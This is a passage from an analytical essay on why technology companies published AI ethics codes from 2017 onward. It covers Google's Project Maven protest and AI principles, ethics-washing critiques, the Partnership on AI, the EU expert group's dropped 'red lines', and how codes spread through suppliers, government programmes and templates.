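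In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. Some of them said executives had become less open and less willing to listen. Staff were still waiting for the ethics policy, although managers had promised an update within a few weeks. The letter now had almost 4,000 signatures. That was less than 5% of the 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but one employee told Bergen, a Bloomberg journalist, that it was among the largest petitions in Google's history. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

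On 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in March 2019. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) described the company as hoping to head off a rebellion. Greene presented the decision more neutrally, saying that Google had always described the contract as an 18-month one, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google published its AI principles on 7 June.

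### Which demands Google's principles met

Google set out seven objectives for its AI work. The first six are that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards. A company with no military customers could have published all six, and they overlap heavily with the themes that Jobin and colleagues found in codes from every kind of issuer. The influence of the protest is clearer in the seventh objective, on limiting harmful uses, and in the list of applications that Google said it would not pursue:

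- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though Google would proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that breaks accepted international norms
- technologies meant for uses that conflict with human rights or with generally recognised international law

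Google also said it would keep working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The table compares these promises with what the protesters wanted.

| What protesters wanted | What Google promised | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter: cancel Maven immediately | No further Maven contract | Work on Maven continued until March 2019 |
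| Staff letter: never build warfare technology, directly or through contractors | No AI for weapons or similar technologies | Other military work was allowed, and the text didn't mention contractors |
| Staff letter: publicise and enforce the policy | Public principles, described as "concrete standards" | The text didn't say who would enforce them or how |
| Academics' letter: no military use of personal data | No surveillance that violates accepted norms | Google didn't say which norms it meant |
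| Some employees who resigned: people, not algorithms, should do this work | "Appropriate human direction and control" | Google could decide what was appropriate |

Google's staff had asked for a ban on all warfare technology, but the company adopted a narrower ban on weapons. According to Bergen, Google was competing for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth at least $10 billion, and a promise to avoid all military work would have ended its bid.

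The principles probably would not have ruled out Maven itself. If the software only flagged images for people to review, Google could argue that its principal purpose was not to injure anyone. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon wanted better analysis partly to improve its targeting of bombing strikes, and a critic could reply that this directly facilitates injury.

Under the seventh objective, Google would also consider whether a technology was generally available, and whether the company was providing general-purpose tools or custom solutions. Google had already said it was supplying open-source software for Maven, while the staff letter described Maven as a "customized AI surveillance engine". A manager could therefore have used the new criteria to defend the contract. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, wrote that Google would meet its remaining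 Maven obligations in a way consistent with the principles, so she evidently didn't think they required it to stop.

### When Google began writing the principles

Greene's post, published on the same day as the principles, connects them with Maven. But she wrote that Google had seen the need for principles "at the start of considering the contract", which would be no later than September 2017, long before the protest. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, a short staff biography, credits Gennai with co-writing the principles with a group of experts in 2017. In March 2018, a month before the open letter, Google was already telling journalists that it was developing "policies and safeguards", although by then staff were arguing about Maven internally.

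In May 2018, by contrast, Bergen reported that the internal backlash had "prompted Pichai to act" and that Pichai and his lieutenants were drafting the principles.

These accounts are compatible if a group began work in 2017 but the company had no agreed text when the protest started. Greene's regret in April suggests that Google had no finished principles when it signed the contract, and staff were still waiting for them in May. The year in the biography may be when the work began. Google also had a reason to prefer an early date, which makes the principles look less like a concession. The protest probably determined when Google published the principles and led it to include a pledge on weapons. Google might well have published the more general objectives anyway, perhaps months later.

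### Cambridge Analytica, Gender Shades and protests at other companies

The Cambridge Analytica scandal was much bigger news than Maven. In March 2018, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* reported that the voter-profiling firm had collected data from millions of Facebook users without their knowledge or permission. It wanted the data to target advertisements for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Just Security, a US law and policy site, described Google's work with the Defense Department as "much-less noticed" while Washington was focused on Facebook.

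The scandal's connection with AI codes is looser, however. People were angry about access to personal data, which is a matter for privacy rules more than for AI principles. Green names Facebook among the companies with ethics teams or advisory boards, but doesn't attribute this to Cambridge Analytica. The scandal may have influenced other companies more, by making the public and technology workers more suspicious of the whole industry. Even so, the concerns Deutsche Telekom named when it presented its AI guidelines two months later barely reflected the scandal.

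In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial AI software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin shade. Each system misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but Microsoft's misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women, and the other two each misclassified nearly 35%.

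The study can't explain the first AI principles from IBM or Microsoft, which came out before it, in January 2017 and January 2018. It may have influenced what companies did about face recognition later in 2018. In December, Microsoft published six principles for the technology, beginning with fairness. Google, in an update six months after its own principles, said it would not offer a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions." But these decisions came ten months after the study, and other pressures had built up in the meantime.

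Some of that pressure came from staff. In June 2018, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce published open letters objecting to their companies' ties to US immigration or border agencies. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) suggests that the Trump administration's separation of migrant families may have prompted these letters.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed the company's immigration contract in a July essay on face recognition, though he said the contract didn't involve that technology. The company therefore made some connection between the protest and its ethical position on face recognition. It published its principles for the technology about six months after the letter. Salesforce kept its border contract and, in December, appointed its first chief ethical and humane use officer. The new job covered much the same subject as the protest, which was about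 how a customer might use the company's products.

Amazon employees also wrote a letter objecting to the company's sale of face recognition software to police. Amazon suspended police use of the software two years later, in June 2020, during nationwide protests against racism and police brutality. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a paper that attributes changes at several companies to a combination of outside research, pressure from workers and investors, and those protests. Amazon's decision is therefore weak evidence for the influence of staff alone, and it concerned a product rather than an ethics code.

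Protests by AI specialists also put pressure on organisations that didn't employ them. In April 2018, 50 people pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because of its work with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked an advisory board to draft ethical principles for AI in war. This was partly to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019). The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use* cites the Google petition as an example of the concerns that preceded the Pentagon's plan.

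### Why a code is an attractive answer to protest

Managers could not easily ignore AI staff in 2018, because these workers were scarce and expensive to replace. Belfield cites a newspaper report that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. He also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. He argues that Google was more exposed than a firm like Palantir because it relied on the public using its services, while Palantir relied on a few large clients.

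A code is useful to a company in this position partly because it's quick to produce. Google published its principles about nine weeks after the staff letter. A code is also public, so it can reassure customers and potential recruits as well as the people protesting, and it costs little to write. Google could publish principles and still complete the Maven contract, whereas cancelling it would have meant breaking an agreement with the Pentagon. Google's separate decision not to seek more Maven work may have been expensive, if its hopes of $250 million a year were realistic.

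A code, even a vague one, also gives staff grounds to object to a project. In their letter about Maven, Google's employees quoted the company's old motto, "don't be evil", and argued that the contract contradicted its core values. A specific pledge on weapons would have given them a much stronger argument. Rules can also spare employees from fighting each project separately. In August 2018, Google's staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and began another protest. Two of them complained that relying on employees to oppose one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

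But companies can withdraw pledges as easily as they publish them, as Google did with its weapons pledge in 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google went ahead with a classified Pentagon contract despite another open letter with around a thousand signatures. A former employee who resigned over Maven told her that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff used to organise. Customers can also protect themselves in advance. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, includes protection from external pressure. If staff pressure helped produce codes in 2018, companies later had less reason to offer them.

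### Companies that had no scandal of their own

Most companies that published codes had not faced a controversy like Google's over Project Maven. The AI Ethics Lab counted 19 company documents from 2018, and only a few companies faced well-known staff protests that year. Neither Deutsche Telekom nor SAP had a comparable AI scandal before publishing its code. On a strict reading, scandals and protests explain only a handful of codes.

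One reply, for which there is some evidence, is that the other companies feared a scandal. Green notes that Alphabet and Microsoft warned investors in official filings that products people considered unethical could damage their reputation and finances. Other companies could draw the same lesson from the news, and many were starting to use similar technology. Deutsche Telekom's concern that AI might adopt human prejudices fits a company that had read about biased software elsewhere. A bank that used AI to assess loans would have had the same reason to worry.

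This reply makes the explanation plausible for many more companies but also harder to test, because almost any company can be said to fear bad publicity. The yearly counts don't help much, since the 2018 count combines codes from before and after March. Better evidence would be internal documents in which managers discuss another company's scandal and then propose a code.

The fear of scandal is also hard to separate from the fear of new laws. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* notes that guidelines began to multiply in 2016, when the public was hearing more about AI scandals. In 2015, for example, Google's photo app had labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Yet AI Myths tentatively attributes the growth in guidelines to companies' fear of regulation. A scandal can create that fear. Within weeks of the Cambridge Analytica reports, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was preparing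 to testify before Congress.

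## The view that companies wanted to hold off binding law

Many critics of AI ethics codes think companies published them mainly to reduce the risk of a law that could ban a product or make it much more expensive to sell. Tan and Hoffmann, who write from inside industry, also list preventing legislation among the companies' aims.

The critics call this "ethics washing", after "greenwashing", meaning that a company talks about ethics to look responsible or avoid regulation, without changing its conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, nine days before Google published its AI principles. The accusation is therefore about as old as the wave of corporate codes.

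### How a code could hold off a law

The argument depends on a chain of events. Legislators notice a problem with AI and begin to consider rules. Companies publish codes and tell the legislators that they are already dealing with it. The legislators, who know less about the technology and have other business, decide to wait. Meanwhile, the companies sell their products, customers come to rely on them, and a ban becomes harder to pass. If a law does come, its drafters need definitions and standards, and the companies already have some to offer.

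Wagner blames governments for this as much as companies. In his view, policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate found ethics an easy alternative, and "ethics" became the new name for industry self-regulation. In one of his examples, a conference panelist from the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI company, repeatedly described DeepMind as ethical. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that.

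Wagner's other example is the European Commission, which announced in 2018 that it would base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those rights are already law, so he asks why the Commission didn't simply call for technology companies to respect them. The Commission also threatened stricter regulation but didn't specify what would trigger the new rules or what they would contain.

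Neither example shows a company stopping a bill. The DeepMind case concerns an existing law, and the company's talk of ethics served as a defence against the charge of breaking it. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), a paper on financial technology, uses the term "ethics lobbying" for both situations. The term covers companies' use of codes to delay or prevent legislation, justify limited compliance, or weaken enforcement.

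Wagner also proposes six minimum criteria for a serious ethical commitment, including independent outside oversight, openness about how the organisation reaches decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law. A company that wanted its code to add to the law rather than replace it could easily provide such a statement.

Hagendorff (2019) makes the claim about legislators most directly, arguing in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that industry codes serve to suggest to them that self-governance is enough and specific laws are unnecessary. His comparison of 21 major guidelines covers their contents, and for the claim about legislators he cites an earlier article by the legal scholar Ryan Calo.

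His comparison offers some indirect support for this view. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in about 80% of the guidelines, and he observes that the most common themes are those that engineers have fixed, or could fix, by technical means. A company that wants to keep selling a product would prefer problems it can fix to questions about whether the product should exist. But engineers writing about what they knew how to do would have produced much the same list.

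In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame describes three options for governments. They can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban it. Ochigame argues that the industry tends to support the first two options and oppose the last, and that its talk of ethics makes this position possible.

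If a city council asks whether the face recognition software its police want to use is fair, the supplier can promise to reduce its error rate for darker-skinned women and keep the contract. But better software doesn't settle whether the police should be identifying people in the street at all. In 2019, San Francisco and three other US cities passed strict bans on the technology. Microsoft, meanwhile, lobbied for less restrictive laws, most notably in Washington state, that would require adjustments such as tests for bias.

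### The Partnership on AI

Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and so had access to internal emails and meetings. The lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had founded in 2016. Quartz's *Letting Facebook control AI regulation* quotes the Partnership's purpose as "to study and formulate best practices" on AI. Universities and campaign groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union also joined, but *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of an academic journal, reports that all the money came from industry. Hagendorff considers the Partnership a typical case, because companies can point to their membership whenever others call for legal regulation.

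The Partnership describes itself as "not a lobbying organization", and its executive director told a congressional committee in April 2018 that it was merely a resource for policymakers. But that November its staff asked academic members to help with a statement on a California bill, telling them there was "room to impact this legislation". The bill would abolish cash bail and expand the use of software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial.

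Ochigame and several colleagues opposed any use of such software to decide whom to jail. The software learns from records of arrests and convictions, which reflect where and whom the police choose to search as well as who commits crimes. The Partnership's statement instead set out minimum requirements for using the software responsibly, including checks for bias and training for users. After the colleagues objected, the staff added that many experts thought no one should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ito complained privately to a hedge fund manager that the Partnership weakened the lab's objections.

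This is good evidence that the Partnership tried to influence law and preferred conditions to a ban. It is weaker evidence of a commercial motive because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold this kind of software. It is also hard to describe asking for requirements on the software's use as preventing regulation.

The founders may not have planned the Partnership as a shield either. In a message about a meeting with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair, Ito wrote that Suleyman had meant the group to be much more substantive than "white washing". Ito thought the group had taken "the trajectory that these things take". If he was right, the Partnership came to protect companies from criticism though no one had set it up to do so. Much of the ethics-washing literature describes what codes and joint bodies did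 for companies rather than why companies created them.

### Facebook's grant in Munich and other research money

In January 2019, Facebook granted $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, criticised the grant in a *Nature* commentary. He also criticised Google's short-lived ethics board and a research programme on fairness in AI that Amazon was funding jointly with the US National Science Foundation. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reports that his main demands were public funding for research on whether AI is fair and beneficial, strict limits on industry's role in policy panels, and access to company data for independent researchers.

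Benkler is concerned about who produces the knowledge that lawmakers use. If Facebook pays for a university institute, the institute's researchers may avoid questions that would embarrass the company, and a parliamentary committee may later consult them as independent experts. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, went further in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), accusing technology companies of funding AI ethics research to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation.

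The National Science Foundation replied to Benkler that Amazon would have no role in choosing which projects to fund, and that Amazon researchers could advise a project only if the grant holders agreed. VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research?* noted that Amazon could still review the budget and negotiate terms before signing. *When There’s no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes research as ethics washing if its conclusions won't significantly affect whether anyone adopts the technology.

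Industry money doesn't always produce agreeable research. The AI Now Institute in New York received some of its funding from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, yet Hagendorff singles out its reports for examining AI's wider social and ecological effects, which most guidelines neglected. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, helped finance the university ethics fund that Ochigame attacks, and he finances The Intercept, which published the attack. The Munich grant makes it plausible that Facebook wanted a friendlier debate about AI. To show that Facebook wanted to delay a law, critics would need more evidence, such as internal messages about the grant's purpose or a case in which the company used the institute's work against a bill.

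### The European Commission's expert group

The European case is better documented, partly because members of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI spoke openly about it. The Commission appointed the group's 52 members in 2018 and asked them first to write ethics guidelines, then to recommend policies and investments, including regulation.

In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations in the group worked on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, considered the group too dominated by industry. SAP, for instance, had one of its AI experts in the group and belonged to a trade association that was also represented. The group's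 chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Metzinger, one of the ethicists, told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger said industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document.

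The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) only advises readers to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern". The final guidelines also describe concerns and tensions, which an organisation should weigh up and document. Treating citizen scoring as a "concern" allows a company to build such a system after recording its reasons, whereas a red line would have prohibited it.

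Other accounts support Metzinger's. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. DigitalEurope is a lobbying association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, a study based on interviews and public discussions, report corporate members insisting that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document". Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agrees with Metzinger, but he isn't an independent witness because the two had worked together on text that the group rejected.

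Some details don't fit a simple story of industry against ethics. Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped draft the red lines. The group also dropped a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control, because two academics threatened to withdraw if it stayed. They were the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The members' outside interests are also hard to check. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release their declarations of independence because they contained personal data. It adds that Access Now, a digital rights group that criticised industry's dominance from inside the expert group, also receives money from technology companies.

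The group presented its final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's introductory page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Klöver and Fanta found the guidelines much more concrete than earlier voluntary codes. Under the guidelines, developers should assess effects on fundamental rights before building a system, and people should be able to demand an explanation when AI has a decisive impact on their lives, but compliance is voluntary.

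In slides dated 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". In a newspaper article the next month, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*, he called them lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on the subject.

The draft had stated that the guidelines were not meant to replace regulation or deter governments from introducing it. Writing them still delayed the group's own work on legislation. In November 2018 the group paused its discussion of legislation because it feared it wouldn't finish the guidelines in time, and the discussion was still on hold in April 2019. Klöver and Fanta point out that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, but they attribute the pause to a tight deadline rather than a request from a company.

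### What critics of the argument reply

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) warns that the reaction against corporate ethics has gone too far. Some critics, she argues, treat moral philosophy itself as a public relations exercise, which she calls "ethics bashing". In her view they make three mistakes. They treat ethics and law as alternatives, although people who write and interpret laws make moral choices. They confuse ethics with companies' self-interested use of the word. And they contrast ethics with social justice, although justice is a moral idea. Anyone who condemns a company for dodging regulation is making an ethical argument.

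Bietti accepts self-regulation in some circumstances, for instance where a public agency is unlikely to be effective and a company's own rules would bring people real improvements. But she describes much of companies' in-house ethics work as a façade, and says it can mislead the public into accepting policies that were previously controversial. She objects to the conclusion that ethics is useless, which doesn't contradict the claim about companies' motives. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, has a related worry that criticism of AI can become a way for people to avoid their own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody.

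A more direct reply is that some companies asked for regulation. In 2018, Microsoft called on the US government to regulate face recognition. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) reports that the company called self-regulation an inadequate substitute for decisions by the public and its elected representatives. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) notes that several companies have acknowledged that government oversight is needed in high-risk areas, and argues that the most committed firms have put their principles into practice.

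These requests suggest that the companies didn't oppose all regulation, but they don't show that the companies would have accepted strict laws. Hagendorff considered Google's 2019 request for AI rules vague and superficial. AI Myths quotes a similar complaint that Mark Zuckerberg called for regulation of Facebook, but on the company's own terms.

A mild law can even help a large company. Suppose a rule on bias testing costs every supplier $2 million a year. That is 0.002% of revenue for a company with $100 billion in sales, and 20% for a start-up with $10 million. Ochigame suggests that some big firms may prefer such a rule to no law.

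Another reply is that the expert group's guidelines fed into later EU legislation. In June 2019 the group's second report recommended a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. The preamble to the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, refers to the guidelines and lists their seven principles. Several of these, including human oversight, robustness and transparency, correspond to binding duties for high-risk systems.

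The Act also deals with most of the red lines Metzinger described. It prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. With exceptions, it bars the police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time. It generally requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It doesn't cover autonomous weapons because it excludes AI used only for military purposes.

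After the Commission published its white paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the expert group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament also pressed for prohibitions, so the Act's bans can't all be credited to the group. Still, the voluntary guidelines, which industry had helped to weaken, became part of the groundwork for the Act. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) holds that voluntary principles can inspire lawmakers, but that governments can't rely on such principles to protect human rights.

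### Preventing, shaping and preparing for law

The claim that companies wanted to "avoid regulation" may refer to quite different aims. A company might want to prevent any binding rule. It might instead accept or even welcome a law, but want it to suit its products. Or it might expect new duties and change its practices early, when this is cheaper. A promise to test AI systems for bias could serve any of these aims, so readers can't identify a company's aim from the text of its code, and its other actions are better evidence.

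| Aim | What the company would do | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a law | Cite its code as a reason not to legislate, and oppose mild bills as well as strict ones | Letters to legislators, replies to consultations, internal emails |
| Shape a law | Propose wording, and support a mild bill against a strict one | Draft amendments, lobbying on competing bills |
| Prepare for a law | Pay for testing and record-keeping in advance | Budgets, staffing, changes to products, audits |

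Companies' behavior after a bill fails can help test this view. A company that wrote its code only to prevent the law no longer needs the code and can neglect it. One that was preparing for the law may also cut back, but it will already have spent money on compliance.

Microsoft seems to have tried to shape the law on face recognition, since it asked for one and lobbied for a mild version. DigitalEurope came closer to trying to prevent binding law, if Pachl described its position correctly, but she was its opponent in the negotiations. Bosch said it was acting ahead of binding EU standards, which suggests it was preparing for them, though the only evidence is the company's own announcement.

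The Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade group whose members include Apple and Google, published AI policy principles in 2017. Its president, Dean Garfield, explained why in an interview relayed by MacRumors' *Industry Group Representing Apple and Google Releases AI Policy Principles*. He said the industry had learned "painful lessons" from staying out of earlier debates about new technology, and that its ability to innovate would depend on how society perceived it. The principles urge governments to be cautious about adopting new laws. The document could easily serve two purposes, since Garfield's explanation fits a wish to shape the debate and the call for caution leans towards a wish to prevent new laws.

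Companies probably also differed from one another. Taylor and Dencik found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics, so evidence about Facebook or Microsoft may not apply to a telephone operator or a bank.

Lobbying records could settle some of these cases, but they have gaps. US federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on, but don't have to state whether it supported or opposed them. Ochigame notes that the Partnership on AI's activities may not have met the legal threshold for registering as a lobbyist. Replies to public consultations are more revealing because they contain a company's requests. The expert group received more than 500 comments on its draft guidelines, and a researcher could compare each company's requests with the promises in its own code.

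## The view that companies copied one another and followed official models

A company that isn't responding to a scandal or trying to block legislation may still publish an AI ethics code because its customers expect one, its competitors have one, or a ministry has asked for one. This could explain why organisations as different as a Finnish bank and a video game software company published codes within a few years of each other.

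### Why organisations grow alike

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, ask why organisations in the same field become so similar. They describe a paradox in which managers make their organisations more alike by rationally trying to change them. They identify three causes. "Coercive" pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on, such as a large customer. "Mimetic" pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers to copy organisations that seem successful. "Normative" pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same standards and take them from one employer to the next.

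The theory also suggests that copying should be common when goals are vague, when people understand a technology poorly, and when a company relies on a few others for something it needs. AI ethics in 2018 easily met the first two conditions. Few managers could have defined a "fair" algorithm, but Google had published principles that they could all read.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) applies related ideas to AI ethics work in companies. An organisation gains legitimacy with customers, journalists and regulators by adopting the policies they expect. If those policies get in the way of its work, it may keep them for show and carry on as before, which sociologists call "decoupling". From outside, this looks the same as ethics washing, but nobody needs to have planned a deception, since managers may only have published what similar companies were publishing.

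### Pressure from customers and partners

Deutsche Telekom made its AI guidelines a condition for suppliers. Its *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2019) requires suppliers to document their algorithms comprehensibly, define who is responsible for each AI system, and make sure that the responsible user can shut it down at any time. Suppliers must also bind their subcontractors to the code. Deutsche Telekom may inspect suppliers' premises and interview their employees, and a supplier that falls short must follow an improvement plan. In the company's July 2020 interview *What do ethical principles have to do with artificial intelligence (AI)?*, Rainer Hoff explained that new suppliers must comply with the guidelines before they can qualify. The 2024 *Supplier Code of Conduct* still refers to the guidelines.

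A firm that wanted to sell chatbots to Deutsche Telekom therefore had a good reason to adopt similar rules. But it only had to accept Deutsche Telekom's code, not publish its own. The requirement also came after the 2018 jump in company codes. Contract terms like these spread rules between companies but may add few public documents.

Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, surveyed 225 AI start-ups in early 2021 and found that 58% had ethical principles for AI. Start-ups that shared data with large technology firms, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were more likely to have them. Start-ups need data to train their products, so the firms that supply it have influence over them. The researchers suggest that technology firms may also pass on their norms through their support programmes for start-ups. They wrote in *Ethics and AI Startups* (2021), a Boston University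 summary of their earlier results, that large technology firms "may be setting norms" in the absence of government regulation.

Only 6% of the start-ups they contacted responded, and founders who cared about ethics may have been more willing to answer. The influence could also run the other way, if technology firms prefer to share data with start-ups that already have principles. The study's 2021 summary reports no relationship between earlier funding and having principles, but the 2022 paper finds that start-ups with institutional funding beyond the first "seed" round were more likely to have them. The link with technology firms appears in both versions and again in *AI Startups and Ethics*, a later presentation by one of the researchers, Impink (2024). Impink also found that having a policy wasn't associated with more funding afterwards, so a start-up that wrote one to impress investors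 probably gained little.

The survey also suggests that the collections missed many codes. The 58% amounts to about 130 start-ups, nearly three times the 45 company documents that the AI Ethics Lab found for 2017 to 2020. Many of the start-ups may have kept their principles internal or put them on a web page that no researcher visited.

### Finland's ethics challenge

Finland is a clear case of companies writing codes at the request of a government programme. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment launched its AI programme in May 2017, according to AlgorithmWatch. Its chairman was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia who later chaired the European Commission's expert group. The ministry's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) states that the programme aimed to make Finland a leading country in applying AI. The programme later issued an "ethics challenge", in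 which companies committed to writing ethical principles for their use of AI.

Digia, a Finnish software company, introduced its principles as part of this challenge. Futurice, a digital consultancy that calls itself a key contributor to the challenge, wrote principles at about the same time and offered to share them with its clients. Other Finnish companies published codes in the same period, possibly for other reasons. Tieto (2018), an IT services company, announced guidelines that October, along with ethics certification for its staff and new jobs for "AI ethics and transparency engineers". Elisa (2019), a telephone operator, set up an internal group of AI experts to review relevant projects against its principles.

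Jobin and colleagues list three documents from Finland, as many as from France or Germany, although Finland has only about 5.5 million people. The three come from the ministry, Tieto and OP Group, a financial company. The list omits the codes from Digia, Futurice and Elisa, so it undercounts Finnish documents.

The ministry's challenge combined official pressure with imitation. A company that ignored it faced no penalty, but its managers could see that competitors had joined. The case also complicates the view that companies used codes to persuade governments not to legislate, because here the government proposed the codes.

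### Who copied whom

Governments were open about following one another. Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), in *Global AI Ethics Documents*, note that documents from the governments of Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand and Tunisia refer to those of other governments. Mexico's describes the country as the first in Latin America "to join this elite club" of nations with an AI strategy. Schiff and colleagues also report that the US Defense Department's AI centre copied Microsoft's idea of appointing "Responsible AI Champions" among its staff.

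Companies are less open about which codes they drew on. In the July 2020 interview, Manuela Mackert, who had led the work on Deutsche Telekom's guidelines, presented the company as one of the first in the world to issue any. A company that wants to look like a leader has little reason to name the codes it borrowed from, so the lack of acknowledgements is weak evidence against copying. Deutsche Telekom did discuss its guidelines with Google and Microsoft, but that doesn't show which ideas, if any, came from them.

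### Templates from consultants and professional bodies

Companies could also start from a template. Taylor and Dencik cite a 2016 publication from the consulting firm Accenture, subtitled "12 Guidelines for Developing Ethics Codes". It came out before almost all the corporate codes and was meant to help other organisations write theirs. Accenture based its "universal principles" on biomedical ethics, which requires researchers to do good, respect people and act justly. The principles mainly cover the duties of individuals who work with data. A company that followed them could therefore write a code that was mostly about its engineers' behaviour, with little on its business model. Accenture and PwC also published frameworks for responsible AI, which Jobin and colleagues include among their 84 documents.

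The most ambitious professional template came from the IEEE, an international association of engineers and the world's largest technical professional body. It published a first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016, a second in 2017 and a "first edition" in 2019. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, describes the document as a framework of principles and recommendations covering ethical values and technical questions. Schiff and colleagues report that the IEEE wanted AI to follow principles that "prioritize human well-being in a given cultural context". Hundreds of people contributed, many of them from companies, so an engineer could help draft the text and then take its ideas back to an employer.

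People who changed jobs also spread these ideas. Meeri Haataja was director of AI at OP, one of the first Finnish companies with a code. In Finland.fi's *Finnish specialist helps make artificial intelligence human-centric*, she recalls wondering how to convince the bank's customers, who also own it, that their data always benefited them. She then went on to develop principles for the field in Europe and globally. Training spread the ideas too. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Leading the Way into the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a machine learning course for industrial employees in autumn 2018 that included ethics. Futurice, which had its own principles, helped organise it.

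Codes had by then become a recognisable type of document. *Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now* (2021) calls guidelines "a familiar format that is easy to adopt and quick to communicate". By 2019, a manager who had to produce a code could fill in the usual headings instead of working out what it should contain, as a manager in 2016 had to.

### National strategies, the OECD and "trustworthy AI"

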